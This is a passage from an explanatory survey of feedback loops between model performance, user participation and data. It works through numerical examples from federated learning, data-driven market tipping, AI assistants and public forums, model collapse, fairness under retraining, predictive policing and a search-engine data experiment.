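Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, model the decision to take part. Let x be the share of contributors taking part in this round, and ΔU(x) the net gain from taking part rather than staying out. Each contributor has a threshold, the smallest gain for which it will join, which reflects its costs and privacy concerns. If F(u) is the share of contributors whose threshold is at most u, participation in the next round is

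x(t+1) = F(ΔU(x(t))).

This rule is the *participation map*. More contributors make a better model, which gives people more reason to join.

In an invented example, 100 hospitals can use a model only if they participate. When a share x of them participates, the model is worth 100x/(x + 0.5) thousand euros a round to each participant. The hospitals' costs are spread evenly between 20 and 80 thousand. The map is then (100x/(x + 0.5) − 20)/60, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and it has equilibria at 0, one third and one half. The slope at one half is 0.83, so that equilibrium is stable. The slope at one third is 1.2, which makes that equilibrium a tipping point.

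If participation starts at 30%, it falls in successive rounds to 29%, 28%, 27%, 25%, 22%, 17%, 9% and then zero. Kim and colleagues call such a collapse a *domino exit*. A coordinator would have little warning, since participation drops by only about a point in each of the first three rounds.

Tipping is impossible if the map's slope stays below 1 everywhere, by the same contraction argument that shows retraining converges. Kim and colleagues call such a system resilient, but its single equilibrium may be a bad one. For example, if joining is never worthwhile, the map is zero everywhere, so its slope is below 1 and the only equilibrium is one where nobody joins.

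### Payments, access and free-riding

Paying each participant 5 thousand euros a round raises the upper equilibrium in the example from 50% to 75% and lowers the tipping point from 33% to 17%. But if new paperwork adds only 1 thousand euros to everyone's costs, both positive equilibria disappear and the project eventually collapses.

The payment can also be temporary. If the coordinator pays 25 thousand a round, participation rises from zero to 74% in three rounds. The coordinator can then stop paying, and participation settles at 50%.

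All this depends on the rule that only participants get the model. Suppose the coordinator gives it to all 100 hospitals. When half of them contribute, one more contributor makes the model worth about 0.5 thousand more to each hospital, or 50 thousand in total. The new contributor receives only 0.5 thousand of that and pays at least 20 thousand, so it is better off not contributing. The same is true of every other hospital, so none contributes. Restricting access prevents this free-riding, but it also shuts out clinics that have no useful data, even though letting them use a finished model would cost very little.

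In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) propose that people who disclose personal details must get more accurate predictions on average, and that people who decline must get predictions at least as accurate as a generic model's. In their example with 101 people, the generic model makes 50 errors and a model that requires everyone's age and sex makes 24. Letting each group choose between the two models reduces the errors to zero. Because the personal details are inputs to a prediction rather than training data, the benefit of disclosing them doesn't depend on how many others do the same, and there is no tipping point.

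Contributors may also choose how much to train. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Incentive-Compatible AI Training Under Renewable-Energy Constraints* (Varsos, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) models contributors who decide in every round whether to join and how many samples to process with the green energy they have. Training stops once the shared model reaches a target accuracy, so each contributor would prefer the others to do the training. The coordinator can penalise those who stay out. It can also send contributors private recommendations that none of them has a reason to disobey, an arrangement game theorists call a *correlated equilibrium*.

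A simple case shows why recommendations can help. Suppose two hospitals each gain 3 if at least one of them trains, and a hospital that trains loses 2. If they decide independently, in one equilibrium each trains with probability one third. Nobody trains 44% of the time, and each hospital's average net gain is 1. If a coordinator instead picks one at random to train and tells the other to rest, both do best by obeying, so one hospital always trains and the average net gain is 2.

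### Paying for good data

A coordinator that pays for quantity may get a lot of bad data. In federated learning, it can't inspect the records, so it has to judge contributions by tests. Kim and colleagues focus mainly on *gaming*, where a contributor raises the score the coordinator sees while making the model worse for its users.

For example, suppose a coordinator pays €4 per record. Careful labelling costs a hospital €3 and hasty labelling costs €1, so haste earns three times the profit. The coordinator secretly tests a tenth of the records and fines the hospital for each one it flags. The tests catch half of the hasty labels they check, but also wrongly flag 5% of the careful ones. Careful work is more profitable once the fine exceeds about €44. Above €200, even careful hospitals lose money and leave.

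Kim and colleagues derive limits like these for sanctions in general. The sanction needed to deter gaming can exceed the one at which useful cooperation stops, although they state that it never does. If the tests wrongly flag 30% of careful records, perhaps because unusual patients look like mistakes, careful hospitals leave when the fine passes €33, while hasty labelling stays profitable up to €60. No fine works in this case, so the coordinator needs better tests. Hospitals with unusual patients would also leave first, and the model may need their data most.

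### A market that tips

Firms that compete for users face a similar feedback loop, in which users supply data, data improve the product, and a better product attracts users. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, study two firms with free, advertising-funded services, such as search engines. Prices are fixed, and the firms take turns to invest in quality. If Δ is firm 1's lead in quality, its share of users is (1 + Δ)/2, up to 100%. A firm whose share was D in the previous round pays

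γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

to raise its quality by x. The second term is the extra cost of innovating without the other firm's user data, and α measures how much those data matter.

In the simplest case, firms care only about the current round, with α = 0.4 and γ = 1. Firm 1 then invests 0.3 + 0.2Δ and firm 2 invests 0.3 − 0.2Δ. Each investment therefore multiplies the existing difference by 1.2 and shifts it by 0.3 in the investing firm's favor. If the firms start with equal quality, firm 1's share after each of firm 2's replies is 53%, 57%, 64%, 72%, 85% and then 95%. Firm 1 wins because it moves first. Firm 2 would win only if it started with more than about 57% of users.

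Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that even when the firms look ahead, the market tips from almost any starting point if their horizon is long enough. Once it has tipped, innovation nearly stops. In the example, each firm ends up adding 0.1 to its quality per turn, firm 2 to win back a few users and firm 1 to take them away again. If the firms give the next round a quarter of the weight of the current one, firm 1 pushes far enough ahead to make firm 2 give up, and then stops investing. Firm 1 is still protected, because its data would let it outdo any comeback at little cost.

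An entrant with the same technology needs more than half the market immediately after its first investment. With the parameters above, matching an incumbent of quality 5 from scratch costs 14.5 times what the whole market earns in a round. Better technology lowers this threshold, but a firm that has it may still rationally stay out. The usual solution is for the incumbent to buy the entrant, which combines the technology with the data but creates no competition.

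Firms can more easily enter markets where nobody uses such data yet. Prüfer and Schottmüller give the example of paper maps, whose publishers never saw how customers used them. A data-driven entrant can start with a worse product and still take over, if entry is worth the cost. If data from its home market also lower its costs in the new market, it can do the same in one market after another, which Prüfer and Schottmüller call a *domino effect*.

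### Learning from everyone, or from one person

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) lets firms compete on price and reaches less pessimistic conclusions. It distinguishes two kinds of learning. In *across-user learning*, each user's data improve the product for everyone, as when drivers' movements improve the traffic predictions in Google Maps. In *within-user learning*, the data improve the product only for the user who supplied them, as when a Nest thermostat adapts to its owner.

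In the basic model, consumers have identical tastes and all buy from whichever firm offers the better deal. Each product has a basic value plus a value from learning, which rises with past sales until it reaches a ceiling. Firms can sell below cost now and recover the money later, so the winner is the firm whose product would have the higher discounted average value if that firm won every round from now on.

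Suppose learning adds 5 to a product's value after each year of sales, up to a ceiling of 10, and firms count next year's money at 90% of this year's. An incumbent at the ceiling gets 10 from learning every year. A newcomer gets 0 in its first year, 5 in its second and 10 from then on, which averages 8.55 when later years are discounted. It can therefore win if its basic product is better by 1.45, even though it starts 10 behind on learning. If the newcomer's ceiling were 15, its average would be 12.2, and it could win with an equally good basic product by charging at least 10 less than the incumbent in the first year. Less patient firms would not offer that discount, because if they counted next year's money at only 50%, the newcomer's average would fall from 12.2 to 4.4.

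This result depends mostly on low introductory prices. If both services had to be free, consumers who learn nothing about the future from their own choice would compare only today's products, and the newcomer's basic product would have to be better by 10. With within-user learning, it would still have to be better by only 1.45, because forward-looking consumers consider how well the product will adapt to them.

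The condition for winning is otherwise the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner makes more profit with across-user learning. With within-user learning, consumers know that buying from the leader will make switching less attractive later, so they demand a lower price.

| | Prüfer and Schottmüller | Hagiu and Wright |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to data | More users make each improvement cheaper, and quality has no ceiling | Value rises with past sales, with or without a ceiling |
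| Prices | Fixed | Set every round, sometimes below cost |
| Foresight | Firms look ahead, and users choose the best current service | Firms look ahead, and so do users when learning is personal |
| Users' tastes | Differ, within limits | Identical |
| When an entrant wins | It gets most users at once or innovates much more cheaply | Its product has the higher long-run value |

One firm wins the whole market in Hagiu and Wright's basic model too, but it is the firm that creates the most value over time. Consumers don't necessarily share in that value, because they get only as good a deal as the losing firm could offer. So the winner keeps the benefit of everything it learns afterwards.

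The wrong firm can win when consumers have to guess what others will do. They have to guess if a product improves while people are using it, because its value then depends on how many others choose it now. In the example, the newcomer needs an advantage of 0.5 if everyone expects others to settle on the better deal, and 1.45 if everyone expects the incumbent to win whenever it can. Combining the two kinds of learning has a similar effect even when products are free. People find it harder to leave a search engine once it has adapted to them, so they want to start with the one that others will keep improving. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably benefits from such expectations, although switching to Bing costs nothing.

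### Making the leader share its data

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, compulsory data sharing removes the cause of tipping, because both firms then have the same costs. In the example with short-sighted firms, each firm then adds 0.5 to its quality per turn, five times as much as after tipping. A lead no longer grows. Total welfare can still fall, because both firms pay for innovation. The model's numerical results suggest that sharing helps when data matter a lot.

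Hagiu and Wright add that the prospect of data sharing can weaken competition before the sharing starts. A newcomer that expects to receive the incumbent's data next year has no reason to attract customers with low prices this year. If sharing is certain after one year, consumers in the example lose from the policy when the newcomer's basic product is better by between 1.36 and 10. But the largest possible loss is about 8.6 per consumer over all years, discounted, whereas consumers gain 90 if the basic products are equally good. In that case the newcomer would not have cut its prices even without the policy, so consumers don't miss out on any price cuts.

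### A threshold for AI firms

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, apply the loop to companies that sell access to large language models. Each company's stock of useful data D changes at the rate

ηQ − μD,

where Q is how much customers use its model, η is the amount of good training data that a unit of use yields, and μ is the rate at which data go stale. Data and computing power together determine how capable the model is, and more capable models win more customers.

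Zhang and Zhang simulated four companies, one of which started with 10% more data. When η/μ was below about 1.5, the head start faded and the companies ended up with equal shares. Above 1.5, the leader took the whole market. They argue that breaking up a dominant company would not help above the threshold, because one of the pieces would take over again, and they recommend requiring companies to share feedback data.

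The threshold has weak support outside the simulation. The ratio η/μ cancels out of Zhang and Zhang's algebra, although they say the threshold closely matches it. At a steady state the stock of data is D = ηQ/μ, so doubling η doubles every company's data and leaves the leader's relative advantage unchanged. With their parameter values, the remaining condition for instability is 1.58 > 0.6, which would make the four-company market unstable at every value of η/μ.

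The paper also treats laggards inconsistently. The value of a company's model depreciates faster the further it falls behind. In the stability analysis, this pushes companies back toward equality, but elsewhere in the paper it drives a "Death Spiral" in which laggards lose revenue and can't afford to catch up. The second reading makes more sense. Zhang and Zhang also didn't measure where the industry is, but chose a baseline of 1.2 to put it below the threshold. Their general point that the outcome depends on whether learning outpaces obsolescence is more credible than the number.

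### The case against inevitable tipping

Hagiu says in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can't* that it is "usually wrong" to believe, as many executives do, that customer data give a company an unbeatable edge. There are good economic reasons to agree with him.

Data has diminishing returns. On the learning curve fitted to Whisper's transcription of Jamaican songs, ten times the data cuts errors by about 46%. If the smaller firm has an error rate of 20%, a rival with ten times the data has an error rate about nine percentage points lower. If the smaller firm's error rate is 2%, the difference is less than one point, which few users would notice, so the larger firm's extra data no longer bring in customers. Prüfer and Schottmüller rule this out by assuming that quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that with a limit the smaller firm would catch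 up, as long as some users always preferred the smaller firm.

Data also age. If 30% of a firm's data become useless each year, its stock can never exceed about 3.3 years' worth. A rival that attracts as many users will have about two thirds of the incumbent's stock after three years, however long the incumbent has been in business. Data on maps, news or slang may decay much faster.

Rivals can also license data, pay people to produce it, or train on a competitor's outputs, as the makers of Alpaca did. An entrant may need only enough data to reach the flat part of the learning curve, and it can buy that much in a single purchase instead of collecting it user by user. It may also have a better algorithm that needs less data. Finally, if users want different things, each firm can keep the group it serves best, as in the segmented equilibria of Dean and colleagues.

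For these reasons, Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, expect data to lock in customers less than ordinary network effects do. A telephone network has ordinary network effects because each user directly values having the others on it.

Some of these forces are not enough on their own to prevent tipping. Ageing of data wipes out a head start, but a firm with a tenth of its rival's users still ends up with a tenth of the data. A ceiling on learning doesn't help a firm that never gets any customers to learn from. Partial imitation may only delay tipping. If each firm in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model could copy 90% of the benefit of its rival's data, differences would grow by 2% per turn instead of 20%, and the market would still tip. The case against tipping is strongest where a small firm can get enough data to be nearly as good as the leader, and weakest for rare requests, where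 even the leader would still improve quickly with more data.

### When a good assistant drains its own source

An AI assistant can also reduce the supply of the data it learns from. Suppose programmers have 1,000 new questions a month. They try the assistant first and post on a public forum only the questions it can't answer. Because software changes quickly, the assistant learns from the forum's latest posts. After a month with n posts, it can answer a share n/(n + 100) of the questions.

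Before the assistant is released, all 1,000 questions go to the forum. The first version learns from them and can answer 91% of questions, so the forum gets only 91 posts the next month. The next version has only those posts to learn from and answers 48%, so 524 questions go back to the forum. The swings shrink until the forum gets about 270 posts a month and the assistant answers 73% of questions. The loop corrects itself because a worse assistant sends people back to the forum, which gives the next version more data.

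But a forum also needs people who answer. Volunteers come for interesting questions and an audience, so the forum has its own participation map, possibly with a tipping point. If volunteers leave for good when there are fewer than 200 posts a month, the forum fails in the first month, although it could have survived indefinitely at 270. Posts fall that far because the assistant starts with data from a full forum. If people moved only halfway to the new level each month, posts would fall to 545, 350, 286 and 273 in successive months, and the forum would survive.

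After the forum is lost, the assistant can still answer old questions but gets steadily worse at new ones, and former forum users have nowhere to return to. The company sees the questions people now ask in private, and sometimes whether an answer worked. This may replace part of the lost data, but competitors can't learn from these private conversations as they could from public posts. The decline of a shared source of data can therefore strengthen the loop in which the leading company's users supply data that helps it attract more users.

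A company with the only assistant would have a reason to keep the forum alive, for instance by paying people to answer questions. With several companies, each can again free-ride on answers the others pay for. If a good public answer costs €3 to obtain and is worth €1 to each of five companies, together they gain €2 from buying it, but a company that buys it alone loses €2.

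## Simulations built on real datasets

In a *semi-synthetic experiment*, researchers take real records, such as loan histories or film ratings, and assume a rule for how people respond to a model. They then retrain the model on the simulated responses for many rounds. The real records determine how much people differ and how well one model can serve them all, which theorists would otherwise have to assume.

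### Borrowers who adjust their applications

Perdomo and colleagues tried out their convergence theorem in a simulation built on a public credit dataset from Kaggle, a site that hosts data competitions. The real data are past borrowers' features, such as monthly income and number of credit lines, and whether each borrower defaulted. They used a subset in which half the borrowers had defaulted. The simulated lender fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default, and adds a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex.

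The simulation assumes everything about how applicants respond. They can change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Each applicant maximizes the drop in their score minus 1/(2ε) times the squared size of the change in their features. They therefore move each changeable feature from x to x − εθ, where θ is the model's weight on that feature. With a weight of 0.01, an applicant lowers the feature by 0.01 units if ε is 1 and by 0.8 units if ε is 80. These changes don't affect whether the applicant defaults.

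Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but diverged when ε was large. Retraining with a single gradient step each round, instead of a complete refit, showed the same pattern but settled more slowly.

The divergence depends on the lender's model as well as on the applicants. Under this rule, everyone shifts a given feature by the same amount, so the differences between applicants stay the same. If the model had a constant term that could change freely, the next refit would offset the whole shift by adjusting that term and leave the other weights unchanged, so retraining would settle at any ε. Retraining can diverge here only if the model lacks such a term or penalises it. Real applicants would differ in how much they know about the model and how easily they can change their finances, so a constant term would offset their responses less completely.

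Jin and colleagues used the same dataset and formula, with ε at 0.1, but also let borrowers leave. They divided the borrowers into two groups by age and made each group's share of the next round depend on its loss in the current one. They then compared ordinary retraining with the three fairness methods described earlier. All three narrowed the gap in loss between the age groups, but stronger penalties raised the average loss. Squaring each person's loss, which requires no group labels, seemed to work best on the credit data. Reweighting the groups by their previous losses seemed to work best on an artificial dataset, so the ranking may not carry over to other data. The penalties also reduced unfairness for a neural network that read handwritten digits, although the convergence theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

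### Autocomplete for two dialects

Hashimoto and colleagues came closer to observing a response, because they asked people whether they would keep using a system. They built ten autocomplete systems from tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English by estimating each writer's demographic group. Five used ordinary training and five used DRO, the robust method that guards against high losses in unknown groups. Each training set had 366,361 tweets, of which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% were in African-American English. All ten were bigram models, which suggest the next word from the previous word alone.

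The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects by clicking letters on an on-screen keyboard, with suggestions in a drop-down menu. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system's suggestions in their own writing. Fifty people tested each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000.

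Hashimoto and colleagues treated the share who answered yes as the retention rate. They had this share for five mixtures of tweets and estimated it for other mixtures by fitting monotonic curves. They then put the curves into their equation for group sizes and simulated many rounds of retraining. DRO raised the median satisfaction of the minority-dialect users from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 0.7 to 0.85. With a constant stream of newcomers, that rise in retention eventually doubles the group's size. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for users of Standard American English.

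However, the study didn't follow users over time. Each participant used one system for about ten minutes and then answered a hypothetical question. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so someone who retyped tweets in African-American English didn't necessarily speak it. A person writing in their own dialect might care more about bad suggestions, or might already have learned to ignore them.

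The survey has other weaknesses. The satisfaction score came from a question about how happy people were with the paid task as a whole. Participants also answered a separate question about the suggestions, but the study used it only as a quality check. With 50 people in each combination, a retention rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, although fitting one curve to several mixtures reduces the noise somewhat. And because every training set was the same size, the study tests the effect of a dialect having little weight in a shared model, but not the effect of a service losing users and having less data overall.

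Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated an artificial example in which two groups share one straight-line classifier. Under ordinary training, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under DRO it stayed at about 80%, and was still 75% when the minority made up only 1% of users. This result is the clearer one, but it involved no real people, and the simulated users left in exact proportion to the error rate.

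### Markets with several learners

Dean and colleagues tested their theory of specialised learners on 2018 census records from California. Three learners predicted people's daily commuting time from their demographics, education, income and means of transport. The users were six racial groups, ranging from 1.2% to 61% of the population. The records determined how well any model would predict each group's commutes, but the researchers assumed that groups would move towards the learners that predicted them better.

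Each group started by dividing its use among the learners, with about a third going to each, and ended up using only one. Total risk fell throughout, although the risk of particular groups and learners sometimes rose. The groups in the real data therefore differed enough to end the even split. But nobody chooses among commute predictors in practice, and the members of a racial group don't all switch together. The experiment would have been a harder test of segmentation if each person had chosen separately.

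In a smaller artificial market with three equal groups and two learners, tiny differences at the start decided which two groups ended up sharing a learner, and all three pairings occurred. When Dean and colleagues added random noise or had the learners refit to limited samples, the market still ended near one of these three outcomes.

Narang and colleagues ran larger tests of overspecialization on three datasets:

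- MovieLens contains film ratings, and they kept 69,474 users and the 200 films with the most ratings. Five learners predicted the ratings.
- Census records cover 38,221 people in Alabama in 2018. Five learners predicted who had a job.
- Amazon reviews come from nine product categories, with up to 30,000 reviews in all. Nine learners predicted whether each review was favourable.

As noted earlier, the researchers invented people's loyalties and matched them to differences between users, which makes overspecialization more likely.

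When 30% of choices followed loyalty and the rest followed quality, some learners ended up far behind a model trained on everyone's data. In one set of census runs, the worst learner was right about 47% of the time (slightly worse than a coin toss), compared with 79% for the model trained on everyone's data. These runs extend the finding beyond Narang and colleagues' theorem, which covers only markets where loyalty decides at least half the choices.

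They then raised loyalty to 70% and let one poorly performing learner train partly on its rivals' predictions. The table shows that learner's performance over the whole population before and after.

| Whom the learner queries | Census accuracy | Film rating error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's favourite learner | 60% → 78% | 6.2 → 3.5 |
| A known market leader | 55% → 75% | 5.1 → 3.1 |
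| All rivals, most of them good | 52% → 77% | 4.7 → 3.1 |
| *Model trained on everyone's data* | *79%* | *about 3.0* |

Querying also helped on the Amazon reviews. When two learners queried at the same time on the census data, one rose from 60% to 78% and the other from 66% to 79%, while the learners that didn't query changed little. Sending some queries to the wrong rival made only a small difference.

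The learner needed few queries, which is not very surprising because the model has only 16 inputs. On the census data, accuracy was about 68% after five queries, 78% after fifty and 79% after a hundred. A small neural network with the same inputs followed the same pattern, but copying a language model would take far more queries.

The film results are weak evidence about good recommender systems. MovieLens ratings run from half a star to five stars, so a learner that guessed 2.75 stars for every film could never be off by more than 2.25 stars, and its mean squared error could not exceed about 5.1. An error of 6.2 is therefore worse than ignoring the data, and even the model trained on everyone's ratings is typically off by about 1.7 stars. Querying clearly improved a very bad model, but a competent one would have less to gain.

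All these figures are averages over the whole population, so they don't show whether the learner's own users got better or worse predictions after it began to learn from rivals.

### Models trained on earlier models' outputs

A learner's data can also deteriorate without anyone leaving, if the data come from its previous model. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, built chains of image models, each learning from the one before. They used two sets of digits, coloured to create a majority and a minority group, and two sets of photographs of faces. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the task was to predict whether human raters had called the person attractive, with gender as the group. In FairFace, the task was to predict gender, with race and age as the groups.

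In one design, an image generator trained on the real data supplied new images throughout, and each classifier was trained on labels from the previous one, so mistakes could pass from one generation to the next as if they were correct labels. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15%, and the gaps between the groups grew. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to the level of guessing within ten generations. On CelebA, the first classifier was already close to guessing because the generator's images represented the real data so badly. This result therefore shows the damage a poor generator can do rather than a gradual feedback loop.

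In the other design, the generators also formed a chain, with each one trained on its predecessor's images. This did more harm. The images stopped being useful for training classifiers after about 15 generations for the simpler digits, 5 for the harder ones and between 1 and 5 for the faces. In CelebA, the minority group's share of the generated images eventually fell to 0%.

The majority did not always take over. The simpler digits blurred into a shape like an 8, which happened to belong to the favoured class. Both colour groups remained, each with about 40% of the images in that class. In the harder digits, a single combination of group and class made up 60% of the images. FairFace images became much worse but kept their balance of groups and classes. A developer who tracks only the balance of groups could therefore miss a serious decline in quality.

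Checking each model against its predecessor doesn't reveal the decline either. By that measure, the classifiers in the first design had nearly 100% accuracy and almost no gap in error rates between groups, because each one was copying the labels it was tested on. Wyllie and colleagues could see the decline only because they had kept some of the original data for testing.

The proposed remedy corrects the sample before each round of training. For a batch of 100 images, the method draws a pool of 125 and sorts them by group and predicted class. With two groups and two classes, it takes 25 images of each combination if the pool has enough. If the pool has only 8 of one combination, it takes all 8 and fills the remaining places at random, mostly with majority images. The limit on the pool represents the effort of finding more examples.

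This corrective sampling reduced the gaps between groups in both sets of digits and in CelebA when the classifiers formed the chain. It didn't help on FairFace, where the generator made too few usable images of most races for the sampling to draw on. When the generators formed a chain too, correcting their training data usually worked better than correcting only the classifiers' data, presumably because it acted before the minority images had disappeared.

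The correction can also conflict with other measures of fairness. For the simpler digits, it kept narrowing the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, but the gap in their error rates began to widen after about 15 generations. Wyllie and colleagues measured errors against the original labels, which they had deliberately biased in the majority's favour, so a method that removes this bias will look less accurate.

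In most of these runs, the training data came entirely from earlier models, which is an extreme assumption. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline, much as fresh human text stabilizes a language model in Hardt's calculation. Wyllie and colleagues also used the mixture to simulate people leaving. They again invented the rule for who remained, drawing the real images in proportion to how often the previous classifier had predicted each combination of group and class. If the classifier rarely gave a group the favourable label, the next sample contained few favourable examples from that group.

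### Patrols that follow their own records

Police patrols can create a feedback loop even if residents never change their behaviour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The urn represents the crime record, which software uses to send patrols where past patrols found crime. Crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day, a problem of selective labels that lenders also face.

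Suppose a patrol finds a crime 60% of the time in North and 50% of the time in South. If each district starts with half the patrols, North soon has more recorded crimes, so it gets more patrols and adds records even faster. North's share of the patrols approaches 100% over time, although South has nearly as much crime.

How fast this happens depends on how long the police keep their records. If they plan each month using only the previous month's records, the ratio of North's patrols to South's grows by a factor of 1.2 every month, so North has 86% of the patrols after ten months and 97% after twenty. If they keep every record, the old balls dilute the new ones. Starting from ten balls of each colour and ignoring chance, North reaches about 71% after 6,000 patrols and 80% only after about 89,000. The proof that one district ends up with all the patrols is correct, but a city that keeps its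 records for a long time might never get close to that.

Chance also affects how patrols are divided. If the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. In one case out of five, one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols through early luck alone.

The correction gives more weight to crimes the police were less likely to find. If North gets 90 of 100 patrols, they find 54 crimes there and 5 in South. Dividing these counts by the districts' shares of patrols, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 60 and 50, which are in the true ratio. North should then get about 55% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues make the same correction with a second draw. After a patrol finds a crime, the police draw another ball and add the new record only if this ball is for the other district. If North's share is p, its records grow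 at 0.6 × p × (1 − p) and South's at 0.5 × (1 − p) × p. The ratio is 6 to 5 whatever p is, so the urn settles at the right proportions.

The weights become unreliable when a district gets very few patrols. With one patrol out of 100, South's estimate for the month is either 0 or 100 crimes, and with no patrols there is nothing to reweight. The police therefore have to keep sending some patrols everywhere. The correction also recovers only the rate at which patrols find crime. If officers record minor offences more readily in North, reweighting preserves that difference.

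Ensign and colleagues show that residents' reports reduce the bias but don't remove it without the correction. In the example with monthly planning and 100 patrols, suppose residents also report six crimes a month in North and five in South. North's share then settles at 73% instead of approaching 100%. With ten times as many reports, it settles at 57%, still slightly above the correct 55%.

The urn assumes that patrols don't affect crime. Perdomo and colleagues mention that patrols may deter crime, in which case the loop could correct itself. If heavy patrolling reduced crime in North enough, patrols there would find less crime than those in South, and the software would send some of them back to South. Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Such records can supply realistic differences between districts, but they don't show how much crime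 would have happened if the patrols had been distributed differently.

### How much depends on the response rule

Real data can show that a mechanism is possible outside constructed examples. The six census groups might have needed almost the same model, which would have given them little reason to separate. The credit data might have produced a model that settled even under strong manipulation. Running a simulation at many response strengths also shows where the outcome changes, and so what someone would need to measure in a real population.

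Real data on features and outcomes cannot show that people respond as the rule says. In the artificial-data test by Jin and colleagues, for example, a group's next share of users is roughly the average of its current share and the other group's fraction of their combined loss. If the losses are equal, that fraction is one half, so a group with 30% of users rises to about 40% in the next round and continues towards 50%. Equal losses therefore lead to equal numbers of users, even if one group is much larger in the population. The rule also keeps each group above 2%, so neither can disappear.

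The autocomplete study shows how to test such an assumption. Suppose 30% of minority users say they would stop under ordinary training and 15% under DRO. If only half of them do, the leaving rates are 15% and 7.5%, and DRO still doubles the number of users in the long run if arrivals are equal. But if another 15% of users leave each round for reasons unrelated to the suggestions, such as changing phones, the leaving rates are 30% and 22.5%, and DRO increases the number of users by only a third. The benefit therefore remains if people exaggerate how readily they would quit, but it shrinks quickly if most departures have other causes.

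Several simulations with the same rule provide less support than their number suggests. Perdomo et al. and Jin et al. used the same credit data and the same formula for manipulation, so the second study can't confirm that borrowers behave this way. Keeping the data fixed and changing only the rule would be more informative. The two tests described earlier that disagreed about DRO used different data as well as different rules for leaving. Someone choosing between DRO and ordinary training for a real service would need to know which errors its former users experienced before leaving.

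## Experiments with real users and search engines

Experiments on working products can measure the user responses that simulations have to assume. Search engines suit these experiments because people use them many times a day, and their clicks both train the engine and record their behavior. Four recent experiments each cover one or two of the links between performance, participation and data, but none measures the full loop over many rounds.

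### What click data do for search results

If most people who type a query choose the same page, a search engine can put that page first for the next person. Google has far more of these clicks than its rivals, but it may also have a better algorithm, so comparing search engines doesn't show whether the clicks or the algorithm make its results better. In April 2020, Klein and colleagues separated the two effects with the help of Cliqz, a small privacy-oriented search engine in Munich.

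The search engine Cliqz counted how often people had clicked each page for each query. For a sample of 5,000 queries, it produced results from its full counts and from eleven smaller amounts of data, down to 0.1%, while keeping the algorithm and the index of web pages the same. Klein and colleagues had 563 online workers and two research assistants rate the top five results produced from five of the twelve amounts of data, for 493 of these queries, on a scale from 1 (as bad as no results) to 7 (completely satisfied). The raters also judged Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, without knowing which engine had produced which list.

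The queries came from people in Germany who used Cliqz's browser or its Firefox extension, whichever search engine they searched with. Klein and colleagues sorted one week's distinct queries by popularity. The table gives the average ratings from their supplement. The last column shows how much Cliqz's rating rose when it used all its data instead of half, after adjusting for differences between raters and between queries.

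| Queries, by popularity | Searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Cliqz | Bing | Google | Cliqz's gain from the second half of its data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 | 0.00 |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 | 0.03 |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 | 0.05 |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 | 0.13 |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 | 0.31 |

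Klein and colleagues call the queries in the last two rows rare queries. They made up 74% of the traffic and, weighted by traffic, account for about 93% of the gap between Cliqz and Google. Cliqz came close to Google on popular queries, so its algorithm evidently worked well when it had enough clicks. More data hardly improved results on popular queries further, but ratings on rare queries were still rising when Cliqz used all its data.

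Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative. Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. Retraining would probably have made the results worse, and a real engine with fewer users would also have noisier counts. But the way Cliqz simulated having half the data works in the other direction. It halved each count and rounded down, so a page with one click for some query ended up with none. An engine with half as many users would lose only about half of these single clicks. Since rare queries have many low counts, the 0.31 in the last row may be too high.

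Missing results also affect the ratings. With 1% of its data, Cliqz returned nothing for half the queries, and Klein and colleagues gave each empty list a rating of 1. Even with all its data, it returned nothing for 16 of the 493 queries, 15 of which were rare. Counting only the queries for which Cliqz always found something shrinks its gap to Google in the rarest class from 1.00 to 0.49. Those queries are probably easier, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily fairer.

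The experiment could test Cliqz with less data but not with Google's data, so Klein and colleagues leave open whether Cliqz could ever have matched Google on rare queries. Cliqz closed its search engine on 1 May 2020, a few days after the experiment.

### Borrowing a market leader's data

Some companies can use a leader's data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese technology company whose app suggests completions while a user types a search. The company picked these suggestions from its own candidates and others it bought from a leading Chinese search engine. For 108 days in 2021, it removed the search engine's candidates for a random half of 2.39 million users. Both groups had the same kind of menu and the same ranking algorithm.

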